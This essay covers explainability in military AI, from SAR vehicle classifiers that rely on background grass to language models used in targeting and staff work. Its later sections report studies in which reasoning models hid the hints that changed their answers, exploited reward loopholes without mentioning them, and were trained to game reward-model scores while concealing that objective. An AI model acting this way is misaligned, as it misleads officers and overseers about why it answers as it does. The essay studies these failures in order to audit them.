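DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory created the MSTAR dataset in the 1990s for training and comparing programs that recognise vehicles in such images. The standard test uses ten vehicles, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer, each in the centre of its own small image. A network learns from images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees, then has to identify the same vehicles at 15 degrees. The best networks get about 99% right. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li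 and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of studies in the field still rely on MSTAR. It also reports that the dataset's makers used three grassland sites, but most of the public images come from one location.

The grass differs from vehicle to vehicle, and it differs in the same way in the training and test images. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares the average brightness of each vehicle with that of the ground around it. In the training images, the BTR-70 personnel carrier is about 2.9 times as bright as its surroundings and the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun about 6.9 times. In the test images, the figures are 3.0 and 7.4. Ranked by this ratio, all ten vehicles come in the same order in both sets, apart from one tie. A network can therefore use the ground to infer a good deal about which vehicle is in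 the image.

One possible explanation is that each vehicle stood on its own patch of grass while the aircraft flew past at both angles. The height, density and wetness of the grass all affect the echo, so the patch would identify the vehicle. But Shaya (2026) writes in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that the collection details that might confirm this are not public. Some of the pattern may also come from image processing. The official conversion tool scales each image to a fixed range of brightness, so a vehicle with a very strong echo could make the grass around it look darker.

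### Dividing the credit

The background can reveal which vehicle is in an image, but a network might not use it. To measure how much a network relies on the background, Li and colleagues used the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. They treated the parts of the image as the players and the network's score for the correct vehicle as the winnings.

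Suppose a network gives the right vehicle a score of 0.6 when shown only the target, 0.5 when shown only the background, 0.9 with both and 0 with neither. The credit for each part depends on which is added first, so the Shapley value averages that credit over every possible order.

| Order | Added by the target | Added by the background |
|---|---|---|
| Target first, then background | 0.6 | 0.3 |
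| Background first, then target | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The two values add up to the full score of 0.9. For an image with $n$ parts, the value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $S$ runs over every combination of the other parts, $|S|$ is the number of parts in it, and $v(S)$ is the score when only those parts are visible. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before part $i$.

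Shapley values can show that a part matters when simpler tests miss it. The invented patrol-boat network needed only the hull or the wake, so covering one part at a time gave a blank map. The hull and the wake each have a Shapley value of 0.4.

The values still don't predict how well a network will score without the background. Another network might score 0.5 on the target alone, 0.4 on the background alone and 0.9 on both. Its Shapley values would also be 0.5 and 0.4, but hiding the background would cut its score to 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the first network.

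Li and colleagues divided each MSTAR image into target, shadow and clutter, and hid regions by replacing them with faint random noise. They trained eight networks on the standard test. The clutter's share of the credit ranged from 27% to 50%, and in four of the eight networks it was larger than the vehicle's. The network that relied on clutter most, ConvNeXt-Tiny, was also the most accurate, at 98.2%. For the four vehicles that stood out least from the ground, the target's value was negative in a small network called A-ConvNet, which means that including the vehicle in the image lowered the network's confidence in the right answer on average.

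The researchers then made the background clutter in each image brighter or darker at random, so that every type of vehicle stood out from the ground by a similar amount. This did not change the texture of the grass.

| Network | Clutter's share, original images | Clutter's share, altered images | Test accuracy, original | Test accuracy, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 36% | 7% | 95.7% | 90.3% |
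| EfficientNet-B0 | 31% | 24% | 92.8% | 77.6% |
| ResNet50 | 38% | 36% | 98.0% | 93.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 50% | 45% | 98.2% | 95.2% |

The clutter's share fell in all eight networks, which confirms that they had been using the clutter's brightness. It fell only slightly in the largest networks, probably because they could still recognise the clutter's texture. Accuracy also fell in all eight, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change, even though it raised the vehicle's share in A-ConvNet from 45% to 70%.

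The exact percentages depend on the noise. No real ground looks like this noise, so a network's score may change partly because the altered picture looks strange.

### Hiding the vehicle

Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, had earlier blacked out parts of the test images for a network that scored 98% on MSTAR. The network still recognised 70% of the BTR-70s when only the clutter was visible, but just 6% when only the vehicle was. The ZSU-23-4 showed the opposite pattern, with 4% recognised from the clutter and 99% from the vehicle. A single figure for the whole network would hide this difference, which matters to anyone deciding which of its identifications to believe.

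Some of these results are hard to interpret. The network also recognised 97% of the ZIL trucks from clutter alone, but Belloni and colleagues suggest that it may have defaulted to "ZIL" in uncertain cases. Accuracy over all ten vehicles fell to 33% when they blacked out the clutter. The training images had no blacked-out backgrounds, so the black itself may have contributed to the drop, as well as the loss of the grass.

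Shaya avoided this problem by training new networks on masked images and testing them on images with the same mask. A black square covered the centre of each image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still identified 73.3% of the vehicles, compared with 10% expected from guessing. Shaya also adjusted the contrast using only the visible pixels, so a strong echo from a hidden vehicle could not darken the ground and help the network identify the vehicle. Shadows cannot explain much of the result either, because a smaller square that left more of them in view raised the accuracy only to 74.9%.

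This test measures something different from the Shapley values. It shows that the background contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles, but not that a network trained on whole images uses it. SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images, scored 99.1% on whole MSTAR images, the same as a network first trained on ordinary photographs. On the background alone, SARATR-X scored 79.2%, about six points higher than the other network. This shows that SARATR-X can use the background better when it is given nothing else, which is a weaker claim than Shaya's conclusion that it relies on the background more.

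### Maps that look right

A heat map of an MSTAR image will often look reassuring, because many methods would highlight a bright vehicle on dark ground whatever the network relied on. Adebayo and colleagues devised a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, all at once or one layer at a time, and compared the saliency maps before and after. For a very simple model, $f(x) = 3x_1 - x_2$, a gradient map consists of the weights 3 and −1, so it changes whenever the weights do. But for real networks, some methods produced maps that barely changed, even though randomising the weights had erased what the network had learned. Such a method works much like an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using the network at all. On MSTAR it would outline the vehicle even if the network relied only on the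 grass.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which left no real connection between image and label to learn. A map that looks the same for this network as for a properly trained one cannot explain why the image has its label. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to detectors, which find objects in a scene as well as name them.

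Passing these tests does not prove that a map shows what the model relies on. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps for a newer type of image network change a great deal when the weights are random, and takes this as a sign that the maps highlight the parts of an image the model uses. They may, but a program that used the weights to scatter bright spots at random would pass too. The result also depends on the pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images built with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, plain gradients and a variant called guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object and passed the test, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

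Another common check hides the areas that a map highlights and measures how quickly the network's score drops. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, warns that the result depends on the size of the hidden patches, what fills them, and whether the tester tracks the score for the network's answer or for the correct one. Two laboratories that make different choices could easily reach different conclusions about the same map.

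### Flaws that nobody suspects

Even a faithful map helps only if someone recognises the flaw it shows. *Deep learning-based explainable target classification for synthetic aperture radar images* (Mandeep, Pannu and Malhi, 2020) applied LIME to an MSTAR classifier with 98.78% accuracy. The paper presented the outlined regions as a justification for the classifier's answers. It did not mention the problem of classifiers relying on the background, which other researchers had described fifteen years earlier.

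Their data may have contained a second unintended clue to the class. The original images of some classes were only 54 pixels across, while others were up to 198, and the team enlarged them all to 200. Enlarging a 54-pixel image to that size blurs it, so a network could have identified some classes by the blur. Nobody tested whether it did. LIME would have been a poor test, because it shows which patches of an image influenced the network, and the blur is in every patch.

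In 2022, Adebayo and a different group of colleagues studied this situation by training networks to rely on false cues planted in the data. They tested whether explanations would reveal a cue to someone who did not already suspect it. The explanations did not, especially when the cue was something like a blurred background, which does not stand out as an object. Some also pointed to a false cue that the network was not using. LIME had worked well in the test with wolves and huskies, but the cue there was snow, which is easy to see and name. The people who noticed the "paranoia" of the Oregon State game agent had an even easier task, because the display gave them a separate bar for damage to friends.

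Researchers continue to test inspection methods on flaws they have planted. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) added noise to the backgrounds of MSTAR images, with a different strength for each vehicle, and in another version linked a single background pixel to the type of vehicle. The researchers then examined what the trained models had learned. Because they had planted the flaws, they could check a method's results against a known answer. But they also knew where to look, unlike a developer with a new dataset.

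Ordinary testing revealed the real flaw in MSTAR more than a decade before an explanation method did. According to Shaya's summary of earlier work, Schumacher and colleagues described the flaw in 2004 and 2005, in work that included a comparison with a British radar dataset, and warned against expecting MSTAR results to hold in real conditions. In 2018, Heiligers and Huizing used saliency maps to show that a network relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles.

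### New ground and new sensors

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built the ATRNet-STAR dataset to replace MSTAR. A drone carried the radar over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings: a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. The researchers could then train a network under some conditions and test it under others. The table shows their results for ConvNeXt, a standard image network.

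| What changed between training and test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (images divided at random) | 96.0% |
| Frequency band of the radar | 88.4% |
| Polarisation of the radar waves | 83.1% |
| Angle at which the radar looked down | 43.1% |
| Side from which it saw the vehicle | 21.1% |
| Terrain | 16.5% |

The network had about 68,000 training images in the first row and between 18,000 and 28,000 in the others, so some of the drop from the first row may be due to less data. The differences among the other rows are too large to be explained by the amount of data. Someone planning to use this network would learn that a new frequency band is a modest problem and new terrain a severe one, which a heat map could not have shown.

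Varied scenery did not stop classifiers from relying on the background either. Shaya hid the vehicles in the ATRNet-STAR images, and a classifier still identified 63.3% of them correctly when the images were divided at random into training and test sets, against 2.5% for guessing. The random division probably explains part of this. The radar recorded each scene in four polarisations, so for any test image, the training set could easily include another image of the same vehicle on the same spot.

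Relying on the background made recognition less accurate on new terrain. Shaya trained a network on the sandstone and bare soil images, where it scored 96.8%, but it scored only 22.8% when tested in the city, the factory and the woodland. When Shaya trained and tested the network with everything outside a square around the vehicle blacked out, it scored 30.8% in the new places, so the background had been causing some of its errors there.

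But this recovered only 8 of the 74 points the network had lost. The square was 80 pixels wide and the box around a typical vehicle only 45, so the square still contained a lot of ground, and a tighter mask might recover more. Liu and colleagues also point to buildings and trees, which can hide part of a vehicle or add their own echoes, changing how the vehicle itself looks to the radar. A developer who fixed only the flaw the explanations revealed would still have a network that was wrong about seven times in ten.

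Shaya also tested the network on radar angles missing from its training images, keeping the number of training images the same. Average accuracy was 57% when the radar's downward angle differed by 15 degrees from the nearest angle in training, 39% when it differed by 30 degrees, and 26% when it differed by 45 degrees.

The network did worse when its training data lacked 60-degree images of some vehicles than when it lacked them for all. In one experiment, it was trained on 30 types of vehicle at both 15 and 60 degrees, but on the other ten only at 15. It recognised those ten at 60 degrees only 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when it had been trained on none of the 40 types at that angle. It classified nearly 90% of the images of the ten as one of the 30 types it had been trained on at 60 degrees. It seems to have learned that any vehicle at 60 degrees must be one of those 30.

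Shaya proposes a remedy that does not require explaining the network. The aircraft's computer has the angle of each image, and the developer knows which angles the training data covered for each vehicle. Software can compare the two and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large. This would warn operators in advance where the system is weak, which a heat map of a single image does not do.

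### What each method costs

Collecting new data takes by far the most work. Eight people spent six months collecting the images for ATRNet-STAR, and sixteen more spent about four months labelling and checking them. If they all worked full time, that is about 112 person-months, not counting project design or the hire of vehicles and sites. The whole project took nearly two years. Collecting images of military vehicles could be harder still, because a developer may have no access to the enemy's equipment.

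Shaya's masking tests need two extra training runs for each setting. Calculating Shapley values for three regions takes only eight versions of each image and no retraining, but someone first has to mark where the vehicle and its shadow are. Li and colleagues could use outlines that other researchers had made from 3D models of the vehicles. The number of image versions doubles with each added region, reaching $2^n$ for $n$ regions. Ten regions need 1,024 versions and 50 would need about a million billion, so software has to estimate the values from a sample when there are many regions.

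The cheap methods are most useful for planning how to use the expensive one. ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny differ by only 0.2 percentage points on the MSTAR test, but the clutter's share is 38% for ResNet50 and 50% for ConvNeXt-Tiny. That gap is a good reason to try both on new terrain before choosing, and to spend the budget on gravel and mud rather than on a second frequency band. It isn't a reason to choose ResNet50 without the trial, because the shares don't show how either network would perform on new terrain.

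Explanations can also help after a test has gone badly. Liu and colleagues needed a test on new terrain to discover the collapse in accuracy, which they suspected was due to the background. Using masked images, Shaya confirmed that the background caused part of the loss and showed how much remained unexplained.

### Explaining military object detectors

Recent designs for military detectors offer explanations to operators as well as developers. *Towards Trustworthy Defense AI* (Al-Omari, Alyousef and colleagues, 2026) describes Digital Shield, which detects 12 kinds of object, such as tanks, soldiers and civilian vehicles, in aerial pictures. It processes 35 frames a second and can use estimated Shapley values to highlight the pixels that contributed to a detection. To maintain that speed, it computes an explanation only when it detects a high-priority object such as a tank, when its confidence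 falls in a middle range such as 0.4 to 0.6, or when the operator asks for one.

This is a sensible way to save time, but it can miss confident mistakes. If the detector mistook a tank for a civilian vehicle with 90% confidence, neither automatic trigger would apply, and the operator would have no particular reason to ask for an explanation. An explanation would also cover only the picture on the screen, so an operator who saw a patch of sand highlighted once might put it down to chance. A developer who saw it highlighted in hundreds of pictures of the same vehicle would have good reason to suspect the training data.

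Testing on unfamiliar places matters as much here as it does for radar. Al-Omari and colleagues write that no scene appears in both the training and test images, which is a stricter test than splitting the images at random. They also write that they used 15% of the images for testing, but by their own counts it was about 5%, or 1,396 images for all 12 kinds of object. That is a small number for judging how well the detector handles particular combinations of object and terrain.

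*From transparency to trust* outlines a doctoral project to explain detectors that combine infrared and ordinary colour cameras. The method should show how much a detector depends on each camera as conditions change. This may suit operators better than a heat map, because they often know when a camera is about to become useless, as a colour camera does at nightfall. The project will also include an experiment to test whether explanations give people justified trust in a detector or lead them to rely on it too much when its reliability changes.

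## Language models that state their own reasons

A heat map of a radar image leaves the reader to work out what the bright areas mean. A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, can put its reasons into sentences. If a staff officer asks why it recommends one weapon over another, it will mention range, weather and the risk to civilians, and it will answer follow-up questions. These reasons may have little to do with how the model reached its answer, even though they are fluent and look like the explanation that FOI's operators and commanders were missing.

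### From Maven to the office computer

The best-documented military use of language models is in Palantir's Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* draws on unpublished Palantir documents that describe tools for asking questions about uploaded documents, setting up assistants with access to an organisation's own data, and building small programs without writing code. Another tool helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

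An anonymous official at the same agency credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Cooper of Central Command, who wrote in March 2026 that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Neither Cooper nor the anonymous official gave an error rate.

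Until 2026 the language model in Maven was Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites reports in the Guardian and the Washington Post that the military used Claude for the strikes on Iran. By then the Pentagon was trying to remove it. In February the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to drop contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

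In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that Maven had moved to other models "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports him saying that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC story in Prensa Libre, reported in October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Later that month, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) said it was still unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement. The reports it cites on the military's difficulty removing Claude date from March, so they don't contradict Michael. But users' preferences and the models' speed are poor evidence that the new models give better advice.

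Language models have also spread to ordinary staff work. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI portal, added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August. One official told Vincent that members of the official's team must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Readers of a staff paper prepared this way cannot easily tell which of its reasons persuaded the officer who signed it and which came from the software.

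### The Air Force trials of 2025

The US Air Force has published some figures on how good machine recommendations are. In July 2025 it held DASH 2, the second in a series of trials of people working with AI, in Las Vegas. Crews had to choose the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. Seven teams of developers watched them do this without help, then had two weeks to build software for the task. DASH 3, held in September, compared military staff from the United States, Canada and Britain with tools from six companies on larger problems, such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled navy ship.

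| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match a weapon to a target | Write a course of action |
| Time taken by people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time taken by software | About 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Usable plans from people | About the same share as from software | 48% |
| Usable plans from software | 70% for one tool | 97% for the best tool |

The software in DASH 2 produced far more output than anyone could check. According to the US Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem and one every 0.6 seconds. If 70% were valid, a crew would have had to reject about 90 bad solutions for each problem. The department says a single adjustment would have raised the valid share from 70% to more than 90%,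 which would still leave up to 30 bad solutions per problem.

The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes one kind of bad option. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said that the software might pair a target with an infrared weapon without considering that the weather was cloudy. "Hallucination" usually means an invented fact, but here the software would have overlooked a real one. Every sentence in a written justification for that choice could still be true, since the weapon might well be in range and powerful enough. To catch the error, a reader would have to notice that the justification did not mention the clouds.

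The 97% in DASH 3 is the score of the best of six tools, so it is partly luck. If six tools each wrote 30 plans, and every plan had a 90% chance of being usable, the top score would average about 96%. That much luck could not explain the gap between 97% and 48%, but the choice of problems might explain much of it. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the Air Force deliberately set problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

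Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, said his team saw no hallucinations in DASH 3. But the software worked from a briefing of about 20 pages, and the company that made the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and reworked the written guidance so the tool could process it. Maven drew on 179 data sources at Central Command in 2024, according to CSIS, and nobody could prepare all of them by hand before each decision. Ohlund said none of the six tools was ready for operational use.

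The trials are also only indirect evidence about language models. The department describes the DASH 2 tools as "AI-enabled microservices", and some may not have used language models. Its evaluators measured the speed, quantity and quality of the plans, but not whether written reasons helped crews reject bad ones.

### Why a stated reason need not be the cause

A language model writes its text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything that came before it. Many current models first write out their working, called a chain of thought, and then give an answer. If $x$ is the user's question with any attached documents, $r$ the reasoning and $y$ the answer, the model in effect draws them in two steps:

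$$r \sim P(r \mid x), \qquad y \sim P(y \mid x, r)$$

where $P(r \mid x)$ is the probability of a piece of reasoning given the question, and $P(y \mid x, r)$ is the probability of an answer given both. The answer can depend on the reasoning, which is an advantage over an explanation that the user requests afterwards, when the answer already exists. But $x$ appears in the second step too, so a sentence in the documents can change the answer without leaving any trace in the reasoning. It can also change the reasoning itself, which then argues for a conclusion that the sentence had already made likely.

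Suppose an officer asks a language model which of two bridges to strike, and the attached file includes a remark that the commander favours the northern one. The model recommends the northern bridge, giving its heavier traffic as the reason. When the officer deletes the remark and asks again, the model recommends the southern bridge, giving as the reason that it is harder to repair. Both reasons may be true, but the commander's preference decided the first recommendation and the model's explanation left it out.

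Researchers at Anthropic used this kind of comparison in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese DeepSeek-R1, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude's did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so greater length does not indicate a more complete account. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned them reward. The models learned to exploit the loophole almost every time, but in most tasks they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

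Both of those models are long out of date. In March 2026, Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download (*Lie to Me*, 2026). The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. The table below covers the five kinds of hint that consisted of added text, with two ways of judging whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| What the hint claimed | Times it changed the answer | Acknowledged, strict judge | Acknowledged, word search first |
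|---|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag listed this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading software expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone had stolen the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

For the word search, software looked for phrases such as "the professor believes" and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. For the strict test, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The gap is widest for the professor, probably because a model can mention an expert's opinion in passing and then give other reasons for the same answer. The strict test is closer to what an officer needs to know. But no person labelled a sample of the cases, so it is hard to say how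 often Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong.

By that test, the models acknowledged the hint in 70% of the cases in which it had changed their answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not do consistently better. In the other 30% of cases, the hint moved the model to a wrong answer and its reasoning did not acknowledge the hint. There were 3,115 such answers, about one in ten of the 29,880 questions with a text hint.

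DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and it scored 39% in the first and 74.8% in the second. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The rise from 25% to 70% in a year therefore shouldn't be read as an improvement. A buyer can't assume that a model's rate on one test will hold for another task. Michael did not name any of the 12 models as a replacement for Claude in Maven.

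The models were best at acknowledging hints that involved breaking rules, and worst at acknowledging those that gave an earlier answer or an expert's opinion. This is worrying for military use, because staff work often includes earlier assessments and senior officers' opinions but rarely includes improperly obtained answers.

The final answer, which is what the user sees, mentions the hint less often than the reasoning does. Young searched each separately for words that referred to the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A more ordinary explanation is that the final answer is a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, an officer who reads only the answer will usually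 see no mention of the hint.

Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning texts remain informative for monitoring even when they are incomplete, since they only need to show signs of trouble often enough. That suits a developer who scans thousands of them for a recurring fault, but an officer with a single recommendation can't tell whether its reasoning belongs to the 70% or the 30%.

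### Reading the network instead of the text

Researchers can also look for the causes of an answer inside the network, where a concept may correspond to a direction in a layer's activations, as in the AlphaZero study. This is often difficult because a language model seems to use far more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

A common remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. For activations $h$, it looks for directions $d_i$ and strengths $f_i$ that make this total as small as possible over many texts:

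$$\Bigl\| h - \sum_i f_i d_i \Bigr\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i, \qquad f_i \ge 0$$

The first term measures the sum's reconstruction error. The second penalises using many directions at once, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts. "Harbour" is the direction (1, 0), "school" is (0, 1) and "radar station" is (0.7, 0.7). If a text produces the activations (0.7, 0.7), the cause could be "radar station" at strength 1, or "harbour" and "school" together at 0.7 each. Both reproduce the activations exactly, but the method chooses "radar station" because its total strength is lower, at 1 rather than 1.4. That is usually the better guess, but it would be wrong for a text about a school beside a harbour.

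Anthropic's 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* tested whether such tools can expose a flaw that a model does not reveal. Researchers trained a model to do whatever it had learned would earn high scores from the software rating its answers, even when this made the answers worse. For instance, it had learned that the software gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They also trained it not to disclose this objective. Four teams that knew nothing about the training then had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model.

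Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the data, and prompts designed to push the model out of its usual role. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but four teams is a tiny sample. If one team was bound to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with restricted access. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show how well they would have done with the weights alone.

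An auditor cannot use a sparse autoencoder without access to the model's activations. Even with access, knowing which concepts are active is far from enough to explain a recommendation, because the recommendation depends on how a large number of concepts act together.

### What a buyer can inspect

In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) treats it as undisputed that Anthropic has no access to Claude once it is running in a national security system. The company does not directly see how the military uses the model and cannot enforce its contract terms by technical means. The version for national security users includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores.

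Officers who see a language model fail may be unable to examine its network, and the company that could do so does not see the failures. If the company learned that the model had repeatedly ignored the weather, it could search for the cause. But if the prompts are classified, someone must first reproduce the fault in an unclassified example.

Anthropic told an appeals court that the Pentagon has the opportunity to test models before deployment, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). A buyer who tests only by question and answer is in the same position as the team that failed. It is unclear whether any of the Pentagon's contracts also let it examine weights, activations or training data. The approvals Claude did receive were a security clearance for the company, after 18 months of vetting, and cloud security certificates. These protect secrets, and a model with such approvals can still give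 false reasons.

Changing the supplier does not remove the problem. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that judges in the federal appeals court also raised this opacity as a concern, and that one said "the model is unpredictable". The California court ruled the government's measures unlawful in August, but Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September. Whichever ruling lasts, Maven's users will work with a model whose network they can't follow.

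Staff who had learned when to doubt Claude's reasons had to start again when they switched to ChatGPT and Grok. Young found large differences even between models from one developer, such as 74.8% and 89.9% for the two from DeepSeek. Michael reasonably argues for keeping several models, since a single supplier may fall behind, but each model needs its own tests.

A military could avoid relying on the vendor by using an open model. Two of the models in Young's study, both from the research institute AI2, come with their weights, data and code, which would give an auditor everything the winning teams had. They answered 73.3% and 67.7% of the questions correctly without hints, against 90.9% for the best model, though much of the gap may be due to their much smaller size. For a task that a modest model can do, such as sorting reports, full inspection may be worth the lower accuracy.

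When the military wants to use a closed model, it can ask the company what it knows about the model. During the negotiations, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's proposed limits came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting rules for military operations. It could reject the rules and still demand the evidence behind them in writing, with the test results. Its own reviewers could then set conditions on use, which would help a commander more than a promise that the model will explain itself.

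### Checking a recommendation on the desk

An officer can check three things about a well-argued recommendation, and the stated reasons help with only some of them. The easiest to check is whether the stated facts are true. If a recommendation includes the claim that a bridge carries 400 lorries a day, it should link to the source report so that the officer can read it. This check catches invented facts, but it would not have caught the error at Minab, where the source itself was wrong.

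Omissions are harder to spot, because a fluent paragraph gives no sign of them. A fixed checklist for each type of weapon, with items such as cloud cover for an infrared seeker, makes the officer look for what the text leaves out. Ordinary software can do much of this checking. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the language model only translates the question into a short program, which then computes the answer. The program therefore shows the steps that produced the answer. The method seems well suited to matching weapons to targets, since range, fuel and weather limits are numbers and rules. It is of little use for judging an enemy commander's intentions, which don't take that form.

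The officer can also test whether a suspicious factor was decisive by removing it and asking again, as with the commander's remark about the bridge. The model's answers may vary from one run to the next, so a single changed answer proves little. Suppose five runs with the remark all recommend the northern bridge, and five without it all recommend the southern one. If the remark made no difference, five answers of each kind would split this way in only one of 126 such tests. Ten runs take a few minutes and need no access to the network's internals. But the test works only for factors the officer thinks of, and a planning file may hold hundreds.

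Asking a second model for its opinion is a quicker but weaker check. If both models read the same file, both will treat a false entry in it as true, and the same remark by the commander may bias both answers.

All of these checks take time, but the software could save enough time to do them. In DASH 3, people took about 19 minutes to produce a plan and the software took less than one, figures that Nellis Air Force Base also reports. A staff that kept to the old timetable would have about 18 minutes to open the sources, go through the list and run the question again without the commander's remark. If the commander instead expects nineteen plans in the time it used to take to produce one, the officer will have a minute for each and will probably spend it reading the reasons rather than checking them.
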